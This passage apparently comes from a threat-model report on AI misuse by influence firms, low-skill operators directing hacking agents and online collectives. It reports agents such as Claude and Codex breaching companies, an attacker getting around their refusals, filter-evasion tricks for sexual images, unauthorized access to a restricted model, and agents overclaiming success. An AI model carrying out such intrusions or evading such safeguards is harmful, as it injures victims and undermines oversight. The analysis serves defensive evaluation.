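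Leaked files about GoLaxy, a Beijing firm affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, give the most detailed view of a company in this business. Goldstein and Benson made the files public through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The files run to 399 pages, according to The Record. GoLaxy publicly offers to analyse public sentiment, but in the files it claims that its "Smart Propaganda System" can reshape opinion on behalf of the Chinese government, according to the New York Times report excerpted by the AI Incident Database. The Vanderbilt researchers told Lawfare that the system collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates fake personas.

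The researchers say that GoLaxy ran campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan and worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025), Benson argues that cost, scale and the need for human labour no longer limit propaganda.

Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, is more cautious. She reports that the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly in testing. Most of the industry's products still depended on human operators. Her account is more convincing than Benson's claim, because a company's descriptions of its own technology are weak evidence of how well it works. Ohlberg thinks generative AI could help most with foreign languages, since Chinese influence firms have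 struggled to find enough staff who can write convincingly for audiences abroad.

Her account of the customers is the most relevant part for a threat model. In 2016, the Chinese central government made government units at every level responsible for responding quickly to online criticism. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax bureaus then began buying monitoring services. More and more authorities, some in small cities with few international connections, also want to monitor Western social media and control thousands of fake accounts. A municipal office would rank very low for technical skill, but it can order these capabilities from a supplier like any other software.

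### AI against professional persuaders

Influence firms could do more than publish articles if AI could persuade people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting by text with a human or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

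| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points.

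The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. A firm might therefore lose little persuasive power by letting its model produce false claims.

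In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while a conversation with a professional canvasser increased it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a company that had raised money for the same charity for years.

These large effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The canvassers' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

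The study measures how a conversation affects people who have agreed to have one, but a campaign first has to get people to agree. Suppose an influence firm messages a million people and 1% of them complete a 14-minute chat. If those 10,000 people respond like the study's participants, the average shift across the million is about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points several months later. Real recipients might also be more suspicious than paid volunteers, or trust a friend's opinion more than a stranger's. But a firm could talk to the same people repeatedly, and nobody yet knows whether the effects would then last or accumulate.

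### Persuasion in OpenAI's frameworks

In April 2025, OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI didn't say which of the framework's five criteria persuasion fails. The most likely one is the requirement that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because influence campaigns usually work slowly and opponents have time to respond.

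OpenAI later included harmful manipulation among the four systemic risks in its Frontier Governance Framework, with influence operations and election interference as examples. But it calls its approach "exploratory", and the framework sets capability levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release may address manipulation better than testing them beforehand.

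There is a good case for this. Any one of LKM's articles might have looked harmless, and a test of the model alone would have missed the deception, which was in the fake newsrooms and the hidden client. But monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic says it can no longer see an influence operation once the content leaves its platform, and Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that some banned or frustrated users have moved to open-source models. Testing before release could also be useful. Evaluators could repeat Hackenburg's experiment with each new model to see whether it is more persuasive than the last, though the result would not predict whether a whole campaign would succeed.

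### Firms that look like ordinary customers

Some AI developers offer restricted models or stronger cyber tools to vetted customers. A company that tests banks' defences and a spyware vendor may both need a model that can find unknown flaws. Both can show a registered business and qualified engineers, and both use the model for the same work until they find a flaw. The testing company then reports the flaw, while the spyware vendor sells a way to exploit it.

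A good professional record doesn't prove that someone is legitimate. Anthropic found an attacker with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies he had also broken into and extorted. A vetting team might have counted those rewards in his favour.

Anthropic has also seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One criminal group, GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. But a registered company that applied openly and had real defensive clients would be harder to identify as a threat than a known criminal group.

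Influence firms' requests can also look like ordinary marketing work. LKM's prompts specified character limits, web formatting and three or four links per article, which are normal requirements for search marketing. A reviewer would have needed to compare several jobs to notice that LKM was having the same story written for opposing sides. Refusing all political or marketing work would stop some of this misuse, but it would also turn away charities, campaigners and honest agencies.

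Vetting teams could ask for evidence that covert firms would struggle to provide. A security company hired to test a bank can show the bank's written permission, which a hack-for-hire firm would have to forge. No single owner can give permission for research on widely used software, so vetting teams could instead check whether the applicant has reported the flaws it found to the software's maker. Some legitimate firms can't name their clients, but they could say what kind of client they serve and agree to audits.

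### Measuring cost, duration and the client

An assessment of commercial attackers should measure the staff hours and money an operation takes as well as whether it succeeds, because a model could save a firm time on work it can already do without one. Evaluators could give two professional teams the same authorised task, with a model available to only one, and record each team's hours and spending until it delivers a result. If both succeed but the team with the model needs 50 hours instead of 200, a firm with similar staff could take on four contracts in the time of one.

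The test should also last long enough to resemble a contract. Clients pay for spyware that still works after a phone update and for fake accounts that survive a platform's investigations. Evaluators could fix some of the flaws the spyware exploits and close some of the accounts during the test, then measure how long the team takes to recover. This should include the time needed to switch to a downloadable model after a ban from a hosted one. For influence campaigns, evaluators would need to count real readers and check several months later whether any change in opinion has lasted.

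An assessment should also describe the client separately from the firm, including who chooses the target, who pays and what the client can do with the result. The same spyware could let a jealous husband read his wife's messages or help a security ministry find people to arrest. In the Chinese government cases that Axios describes, officials used Claude to select possible targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring of their movements. A commercial firm could sell officials such a list of names, but the officials have the power to detain the people on it.

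## Low-skill operators who direct capable agents

Someone who can't hack can pay a firm to do it or, increasingly, give the job to an AI agent. The agent costs far less and has no employees who might talk to the police, although it may refuse. The person who sets the agent's task is its operator. A skill ranking would put this operator at the bottom, which used to be a fair guide to how much damage he could do alone. Whether the ranking is still a fair guide depends on how many steps of an attack the agent can carry out and how hard the remaining steps are.

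### Advice and execution in a chain of steps

A novice who wants to get into a website and has only knowledge uplift still has to run the tools, read their output and work out why an attempt failed, whereas an agent that provides execution uplift does all of this for him.

Anthropic assesses uplift in cyberattacks by speed, scale and depth. Speed works well as a measure for people who could already attack without AI. CybersecAsia, for example, reports that investigators estimate AI made one group of attackers 30 to 50% faster. A person who couldn't have carried out the attack without AI has no unaided speed to compare against, so their chance of completing it is a better measure.

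An attack is a chain of steps, and the attacker has to succeed at every one. If p₁ is the chance of success at the first step, p₂ at the second and so on, the chance of completing six steps is:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

The numbers in this example are invented. A novice has a 0.5 chance of succeeding at each of six steps. Advice raises that chance to 0.9 at the two steps that mostly require information, and an agent raises it to 0.9 at all six.

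| Step | Alone | With advice | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a promising target | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Identify a likely flaw | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Get a working exploit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Enter the system | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Find the valuable data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Copy the data out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Whole chain** | **1.6%** | **5.1%** | **53%** |

Raising the chance of success at one step from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the novice's overall chance by 1.8. Advice improves two steps this much, which roughly triples his overall chance, while the agent improves six, which makes him 34 times as likely to succeed.

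The calculation assumes that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another. Real steps are often linked. For example, a company that neglects its website probably neglects its database too. In an extreme case, half of all targets might be so weak that the novice succeeds at every step, and the other half so strong that he fails at every step. His average chance at each step would still be 0.5, but he would complete the whole chain half the time, not 1.6% of the time as the calculation predicts. This assumption can greatly exaggerate how much an agent adds. Evaluators can avoid the error by measuring the success rate at each step only among attempts that completed the previous one. Multiplying those rates gives the correct result whether or not the steps are linked.

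### The 2025 extortion case and the OALABS logs

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had caught a criminal using Claude to extort organisations, an early public example of execution uplift. *'Agentic AI Has Been Weaponized'* (James, 2025) reports at least 17 victims and demands of up to $500,000. Claude helped find vulnerable companies, write malware, sort the stolen data and draft the ransom notes. James describes the hackers in Anthropic's report as having little or no technical knowledge. The amount the extortionist made is not public.

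GTG-1002, the espionage group that Anthropic detected that September, also had Claude carry out most of its attacks. A year later, AI executed or coordinated the work in most of the cyber operations that Anthropic chose to describe.

In June 2026, researchers at OALABS (Open Analysis) published an analysis of one attacker's complete working files. He had copied two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, onto someone else's server. The owner noticed, downloaded everything and gave it to the researchers. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the researchers recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions, including the attacker's prompts and the models' reasoning.

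The logs documented breaches of at least 14 companies. The attacker often gave vague instructions such as "recon this" and left Claude to research the target's exposed services, identify possible flaws, write the exploits and collect the data. Claude then wrote a report on each successful breach, including an estimate of the stolen data's dollar value. The researchers concluded that the agent supplied much of the technical ability that the attacker seemed to lack.

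Claude blocked him for policy reasons nine times and Codex once, mostly when he asked how to make money from the data, and he got around most of these refusals. Ten blocks in more than 1,000 sessions is a low rate, but it doesn't show what share of harmful requests the models refused, because some of the sessions were harmless. The researchers doubt that broader refusals would help, because they expect such refusals to hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to less restrictive models.

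The logs contain no evidence that the attacker earned anything. They also don't show how often he failed, because the published figure of 14 covers only successes. He was probably not a complete beginner, since he had got into the server where he ran the agents and had a collection of other people's Claude installations, although an agent may have helped him with that too.

### The operator who attacked 1,200 sites

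NorForge, a security company, has published findings on Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. The findings include both successes and failures. Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026) explains how the program works. The operator enters a starting point, such as a web address, and a goal. An agent decides what to try next, tries it and posts what it has learned on a shared board for the other agents to use. This cycle repeats, bringing the agents closer to the goal if all goes well. The operator can add hints to the board but doesn't have to.

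Fagerland found more than 20 Cairn control panels left open on the internet, likely by criminals, and could watch their attacks in progress. The most active operator wrote in Chinese and attacked online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. Reuters, which received the findings before their publication on 19 October 2026, reports that the operator's instructions came to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, enough for a few sentences. In about three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100. Fagerland estimated that they used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that developers charge for when people use their models.

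These figures imply a success rate of about 8% (100 ÷ 1,200) and costs of about $4 per attempt and $50 per breach. Other accounts of the findings differ slightly. Lowyat.NET's *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* gives an average success rate of about 10% and attributes 1,139 of 1,269 attacks to the Chinese-language operator. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives a cost of around $5 per attack. Dividing that $5 by the 10% success rate also gives $50 per breach.

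The $50 per breach is a rough minimum. NorForge had no usage data to calculate it exactly, and the figure covers only the AI, as Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website* points out. The operator also needed servers and a list of targets. But even if the full cost were ten times as high, a person with a modest income could afford $500 per breach.

The operator could tolerate an 8% success rate because the agents could work on many sites at once. The same rate would discourage someone who had to do the work himself. Successful intrusions typically took the agents about 23 hours each, so a hundred of them required about 2,300 hours. One person working at the same pace would need more than a year of full-time work, without counting the eleven hundred failures.

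Some of the breaches may have been minor. SharkNinja, a maker of home appliances, told Reuters that the hackers had reached only a separate site with product support information. Deere, a farm equipment company, had no indication that the hackers had accessed sensitive data. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents took. If the count of successes relies on the agents' own reports, it may also be too high, since models sometimes claim results they didn't achieve.

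### Why short instructions don't prove low skill

Nobody has established how skilled the Chinese-language operator is. A beginner with nothing to add could have written the short instructions, but so could an expert who knew the agents needed no more detail. According to one typical task that Fagerland translated, the target sites were real shops with 200,000 to 1.5 million visits, and a program had checked that each accepted orders. Fagerland thinks the operator automated much of the work of feeding tasks to the agents. That suggests the operator has some technical ability or had an agent build the system. The operator also left the control panels open to strangers, which suggests carelessness but not necessarily a lack of skill.

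A second Cairn campaign shows why prompt length is a poor measure of an attacker's skill. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers had used Cairn against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. They gained access or took data at ten, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). The attackers often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal, but they had modified Cairn and added their own set of exploitation skills. One task also contained network addresses and shared passwords that someone had gathered beforehand. Unit 42 believes, with moderate confidence, that the attackers were collecting intelligence in China's interest.

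This weakens Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts, in which Claude graded users' skill from their prompts and use of tools. It is also a reason for care with the word "low-level", which Anthropic applies to political hackers whom AI has made far more dangerous. Anthropic's example is a French-speaking operator who used a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress to break into at least four sites. He also took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign management platform. He developed the exploit with Claude, but he also built his own scanner for finding exposed access keys. It is hard to say how much he could have done without AI.

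Fagerland and Unit 42 describe the agents' abilities differently. Fagerland was impressed by a case in which the agents found no flaws in a company's main application, searched for related systems, discovered a control panel and worked for hours on a subtle weakness in it. He told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff", referring to beginners who just run other people's tools. Unit 42 thinks the agents in its case increased the number of attacks but not their complexity, since the flaws were mostly familiar ones such as weak passwords and unpatched software. These views are compatible, because an agent that tries familiar methods for 23 hours can get into systems that a beginner would give up on after one.

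The evidence also comes disproportionately from careless attackers. OALABS had its logs because the attacker ran his agents on someone else's server, and Fagerland could watch operators who had left their panels open. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* likewise relies on prompt logs that attackers left on computers. Operators who clean up after themselves are harder to study, so these cases can't show what share of the people who direct agents are unskilled.

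### The Hermes Agent campaign

In another campaign that Unit 42 investigated, the agent failed and its operator did better by hand. The operator, a Chinese speaker who describes himself as a security researcher, used a DeepSeek model through Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that lets a model run commands on a computer. He sent the agent tasks over Telegram. Unit 42 recovered the log of one session from 7 May 2026.

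The agent started with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a published exploit, found 84 installations on the internet and identified one running a vulnerable version. The exploit failed because it required a setting that the installation lacked. The log shows no further instructions, but the agent went on to look for a better target. It compared ten families of products and chose n8n, a popular program for automating office tasks, with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of them, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. None had the publicly accessible form the exploit needed. The log ends after a scan of more than 50 others, which also found no way in.

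The operator succeeded in the attacks where he chose the flaws and ran the exploits himself, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 installations of a programming tool.

The agent did well at every step except gaining access. It picked targets, found exploits and checked versions in minutes, work that Unit 42 estimates would have taken a person hundreds of hours. But an attack requires every step to succeed, so if the chance of success at one step is zero, the chance of completing the attack is also zero. An evaluator who averaged the agent's scores across the steps might have missed this and called it a capable attacker.

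Unit 42 thinks the agent came close to succeeding, because it would have succeeded against targets with weaker settings. This is possible, but the agent found only four vulnerable installations, too few to show how common such settings are. The campaign also doesn't show what a low-skill operator would have achieved, because this operator had skills of his own, and a beginner who gave the agent the same task would presumably have gained nothing.

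The later Cairn campaigns went much better for the attackers, but that doesn't prove that agents improved between May and October, because the models, frameworks and targets were different. The Hermes session also relied on two published exploits, while the Cairn agents could spend a day or more trying different approaches on a single site.

### A laboratory trial of advice from chatbots

The strongest evidence against large uplift for novices comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. Some could use language models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

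The trial is more informative than the March 2026 test of biosecurity knowledge described at the start, because participants had to do the physical work themselves. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew which group had done better, and independent judges assessed the results. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. With about 77 people in each group, 5.2% and 6.6% correspond to four people and five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Advice that more than tripled the chance of completing the invented chain, from 1.6% to 5.1%, would raise the expected number of successes in a group of 77 only from about one to four. A trial of this size would often miss such an effect.

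The result also applies to knowledge uplift, which is a different kind of help from that in the cyber cases. The models, which were available in mid-2025, could explain a procedure, but the novices had to handle the liquids, keep the cells alive and notice contamination. An agent can carry out almost every step of a computer intrusion, so it can replace the novice instead of advising him, but few novices have a laboratory that an agent could run.

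This trial shows that good answers from a model may do little for someone who has to act on them in the physical world. It is not evidence that unskilled people can't carry out cyberattacks with agents, nor do Fagerland's findings imply that such people can now make biological weapons. The trial would have to be repeated with newer models, and with agents if automated laboratory equipment became easy for novices to use.

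### Trials with minimal instructions

To find out what a low-skill operator can do, evaluators should give volunteers without security training an agent, a small budget and a one-line goal, such as copying a marked file from any of the practice companies on a list. The evaluators shouldn't suggest better prompts or restart the agent when it gets stuck, because a real beginner wouldn't have an expert's help.

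Comparing several groups would show how much of an attack's success comes from the agent's execution and how much from the operator's skill. If novices with an agent do much better than novices with a chatbot that can only give advice, the difference comes from the agent carrying out the attack. If security professionals do much better than novices with the same agent and budget, the operator's skill still matters. A small gap, such as professionals breaking into 9% of the companies and novices into 8%, would mean that skill hardly matters.

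The second comparison is important because it helps estimate how many people could carry out an attack. A test with professionals can show the most that anyone could do with the agent, but not whether only a few thousand specialists could do it or millions of ordinary users could too. If ordinary users do as well as specialists, the number of attacks may depend mainly on how many people want to carry them out.

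The trial also needs many targets. Suppose an agent gets into one target in twelve, as NorForge's figures imply, and its results at different targets are independent. With five practice companies, it has a 65% chance of getting into none of them, and the evaluators might call it harmless. With 50 companies, that chance falls to about 1%. The companies should also vary in how well they protect themselves, because an operator who doesn't care whom he attacks needs to get into only the weakest ones.

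Each attempt should run from the choice of a target to the final goal. Many tests start an agent partway through, for example by telling it which server has the flaw. This helps evaluators find the step where the agent fails, but an agent that passes a separate test of each step may still fail to connect them, perhaps because it forgets a password it found earlier. Evaluators should also record every human message after the initial instruction, since a few hints from a professional could account for much of the result.

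To find the cost per success, evaluators should divide what the operator spent on all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. They could then compare the result with what an attacker might earn. At $50 per breach, a criminal who makes money from one breach in a hundred has to earn $5,000 from it to break even. If he uses stolen accounts, as the attacker in the OALABS case did, someone else pays for the tokens, so he may need to earn almost nothing.

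### Getting paid and avoiding arrest

A criminal who has copied a company's data still has to turn it into money. Suppose this is a seventh step in the invented chain, and a beginner has a 5% chance of managing it. The agent gives him a 53% chance of getting the data, so his chance of making money is 2.7% (0.53 × 0.05). In the OALABS case, the attacker eventually obtained a list of ways to profit, including extortion and selling the data. The list gave him only knowledge uplift, and he would still have had to find a buyer he could trust or frighten a company into paying. The logs cover only what he did with the agents, so he may have made money elsewhere.

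He was also bad at hiding his identity. He asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name, and later confirmed his home internet address to it while troubleshooting one of his own machines. Agents can also expose operators without their knowledge. In the Hermes case, the operator asked for a file server, and the agent shared his entire home directory, including his access keys and target lists. This exposed the campaign to Unit 42, even though he had deleted files after using them elsewhere. A beginner would be even less likely to notice such a mistake.

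These difficulties protect the public less than they might seem to. The 14 companies still had to deal with the breaches, whether or not the attacker made any money. Someone who wants to shut down a hospital's computers out of anger doesn't need to be paid, so his attack is complete when the computers stop working. The risk of arrest may not deter him.

Assessments should therefore report separately how often an operator gains access, causes damage, gets paid and avoids identification. The last two are harder to test, but evaluators could have experienced negotiators play the victims and decide whether to pay. They could also give investigators the traces each volunteer left and measure how long they take to identify the volunteer. If identification takes two weeks, an agent that attacks 50 companies a day would attack 700 before investigators identified its operator.

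## Loose online collectives

An attacker who can't do everything alone may also get help from strangers in a loose online collective. Members share tools and aims, but nobody is in command and people come and go. They may meet on Discord or Telegram and know each other only by nicknames. If one member writes excellent exploits, all the others can run them, even if most are beginners. The group's abilities therefore depend mainly on how skilled its best member is and how fast the others get that member's work, rather than on the average member's skill.

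Unlike a criminal gang or a spy agency, a loose online collective can't order its members to do dull work or keep secrets. It partly makes up for this by having hundreds of people who can each try whatever interests them and post the results.

### Pooling access and knowledge

Suppose one member of a channel works in a company's call centre, another has found the company's leaked staff manual, and a third is good at impersonating managers on the phone. The manual lists the questions the help desk asks before it resets a password. The impersonator answers them, and the call-centre worker explains where the customer records are. An evaluator who tested each person separately might find that none of them could get the records alone.

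Members of an online collective can easily share passwords, scripts and jailbreak prompts, which work for almost anyone who copies them. They can share a laboratory protocol just as easily, but each reader still needs practice to carry it out. Novices in Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, struggled to keep cells alive. Sharing material this way should therefore help more with cyberattacks than with biological weapons, at least while people do laboratory work by hand.

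Hackers in a group used to need enough skill to adapt a shared exploit to each new target. Now whoever wrote the exploit can also share an agent's instructions and tools, and the agent can do the adapting. The attackers Unit 42 studied had added their own exploitation skills to Cairn and could have posted that package for others to use.

### The chance that somebody succeeds

If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

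1 − (1 − p)^n

Here (1 − p)^n is the chance that every attempt fails. With p = 0.01 and n = 200, the chance of at least one success is about 87%. If a developer has five testers who each make one attempt with the same chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 95%.

Because members differ in ability, a more exact calculation multiplies each person's chance of failing to find the chance that everyone fails. Suppose 199 members each have a 0.1% chance of success and one has a 50% chance. The average is about 0.35%, but the chance that at least one member succeeds is 59%. If the strongest member leaves, that falls to 18%.

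Real attempts are often correlated, because people in the same channel read the same posts and try the same tricks. Suppose the 200 attempts consist of only 20 ideas, and ten people try each idea in exactly the same way, so that all ten succeed or all ten fail. The chance of at least one success drops from 87% to 18%. Talking to each other can therefore hurt a group's chances if everyone copies the most popular idea, though it can help if members also post their failures and others try something different.

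Sharing clearly helps after the first success. If members keep their methods to themselves, an average of two out of 200 will succeed. If the first success gives everyone a working method, the expected number is about 173 (200 × 0.866). If the group has only 20 distinct ideas, the expected number of successes is still about 36.

Sharing a jailbreak quickly matters because developers fix the flaws they find. Suppose a jailbreak works for three days before the developer blocks it. If the person who discovers it immediately posts it to a collective of 200 members, they get a combined 600 days of use. If that person waits two days, they get only about 200.

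### The Mythos Preview case

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 40 technology firms and other institutions early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix them before attackers could exploit them. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since.

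Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and on documents it had seen. Screenshots and a live demonstration also supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* includes the person's explanation of how the group gained access. The members belong to a Discord channel that hunts for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search GitHub and other sites for details that developers have left exposed. The group guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic used for its other models, which had been revealed in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that works with several leading AI developers. The person also had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software from contract work for a company that evaluates the models.

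The group may have needed both the guess and the contractor's login, since knowing the location would presumably not have let them in without a login, and a contractor with only a login might not have known where to look. Accounts of how the other members got in differ slightly. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used the contractor's credentials, while Tom's Hardware says the contractor gave colleagues access to the model. In both accounts, several people got in through one person's legitimate access.

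In AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson says that the company is investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through an outside vendor's environment. The statement doesn't confirm that anyone got in, and it doesn't mention the reported Discord channel, guessed address or contractor's login. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* attributes to a spokesperson the stronger claim that the breach stayed within the vendor's environment. The investigation was still at an early stage, so the access could have spread without Anthropic having found evidence of it yet.

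The investigation's outcome is apparently still not public. Jungco wrote in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* on 22 April that the full scope of the access was unclear. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. The company doesn't seem to have confirmed or denied this.

The source said that the group wanted to play with new models and had no wish to do damage, and that members built things like simple websites and didn't give Mythos any cybersecurity tasks. That may be true, but the source also said they chose simple tasks to avoid detection. The source was apparently the contractor whose access the group was using, and so had an obvious interest in describing the use as harmless. Even if every member was merely curious, the reported account mentions nothing that would have stopped one of them from passing the access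 to someone with other motives.

If Bloomberg's source is right, these hobbyists did better than GTG-50020 because one of them already had a login. GTG-50020, the criminal group that failed to reach an unreleased Claude model, would probably have ranked higher on skill and resources.

The case also shows how hard it is to restrict a model by choosing who may use it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, Contrast Security's chief information security officer, who said a leak "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. This is the repeated-tries argument applied to people who might let somebody in. But the reported route went through a vendor that worked for Anthropic, so a count of staff at the Glasswing companies would not have covered it.

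Lindner also argued that if a random Discord group had Mythos, China must already have breached it too. This argument is weaker. China's intelligence agencies have far more hackers and money, but the Discord group happened to include someone with a login, whom an agency would first have had to identify and recruit. Calling the incident a leak of the model is also misleading. Nobody has reported that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic or its vendor could still cut off access.

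The group had access to Mythos before CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, did (Tech Brew, 2026). The group's advantage over the public lasted about two months, until June, when Anthropic released a model of the same class with additional safeguards.

### LAPSUS$ and Scattered Spider

LAPSUS$ broke into companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Okta in 2021 and 2022. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board examined the attacks in 2023 and described a loosely organised group whose members included juveniles. The group got into well-defended companies mostly by simple means, such as taking over employees' phone numbers and tricking people into approving logins. It also advertised on Telegram for employees who would sell it access.

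LAPSUS$ relied heavily on a few people. A London court heard that one teenage member hacked the games company Rockstar from a hotel room while he was on bail. The police had taken his laptop, so he used a phone, the hotel television and a streaming stick. An assessment based on the typical member's skill or equipment would not have predicted this attack.

Security companies use the name Scattered Spider for a changing set of mostly young, English-speaking hackers, active since 2022. Their best-known method is to phone a company's help desk, pretend to be an employee and ask for a new password. This requires confidence and fluent English more than programming skill. Investigators have linked the group to attacks on two American casino companies in 2023. Press reports also linked it to the 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer, which expected the attack to reduce its operating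 profit by about £300 million.

In August 2025, a Telegram channel called Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters appeared, combining the names of Scattered Spider, LAPSUS$ and ShinyHunters, an extortion group. It was unclear how many of its members had belonged to any of the three. Analysts who track each group separately would have to decide whether this was an alliance, a new group or a few people borrowing famous names, but the answer matters less to a company protecting its help desk, because the same trick works whatever name the attackers use.

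### How these groups use AI

Public evidence about these groups' use of AI is limited. In September 2025, the security company EclecticIQ reported that ShinyHunters was combining AI-assisted phone scams with help from insiders. An AI system that can hold a phone conversation could call hundreds of help desks in an evening, which would increase n in the formula. But the attempts would not be independent, because a company that noticed the calls could warn others.

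That November, an administrator of Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters told the journalist Brian Krebs that the group's new ransomware was a version of an older program, Hellcat, modified with AI tools. Criminals have reasons to exaggerate, but the claim fits how collectives work. Someone shares a program, and a member uses an AI system to adapt it instead of writing a new one. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a more recent case of an attacker using Claude, but the attacker's links to ShinyHunters are only suspected, and one person's use is weak evidence about a whole group.

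None of this shows how much AI has added to what the groups could already do. Scattered Spider's members were persuading help desks before AI voices were convincing, and a fluent caller may gain little from an AI voice. The uplift could be larger for members who don't speak English well, or who don't know what to do once they get into a network. Evaluators would need to test these tasks separately.

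### Sharing prompts to make sexual images

Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, which spread on X in January 2024, are an early example of people pooling their attempts to get past an AI system's safeguards. The news site 404 Media traced images to a Telegram group where members recommended Microsoft's free image generator and shared ways around its filters, such as misspelling or altering celebrities' names and describing a scene without sexual terms. The research company Graphika found that users of the message board 4chan had treated getting past such filters as a game.

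One post on X received more than 45 million views before the platform removed it. Most of the people who saw or reposted the images had not made any, and those who had needed only the skill to copy a sentence. Unlike Storm-2139, which had toolmakers and paid services, the Telegram group needed only a place to post prompts that worked.

Microsoft changed its filters afterwards. Blocking a published prompt stops everyone who relies on it, which gives defenders an advantage over groups that share openly. But members can see which prompts have stopped working and look for replacements together, so the developer has to fix the general weakness as well as block the particular wording.

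### Whether collectives last long enough to matter

A developer might reasonably doubt that such groups deserve much attention, because people who join for fun lose interest, quarrel or boast until the police find them. LAPSUS$ fell quiet in September 2022, about a year after it appeared, following a series of arrests. After British police arrested four people in July 2025 over the retail attacks, Google's security company Mandiant said it had seen no new intrusions that it could attribute directly to Scattered Spider.

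In the same statement, Mandiant warned that other attackers were using similar methods. Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters appeared within weeks. The group announced in September that it was shutting down, but by October it was running a website where it threatened to publish data from dozens of companies. Trustwave, another security company, counted at least 16 times between August and November 2025 that the group lost its Telegram channels and created new ones. Arrests and bans evidently disrupt the people involved, but their methods and audience can survive.

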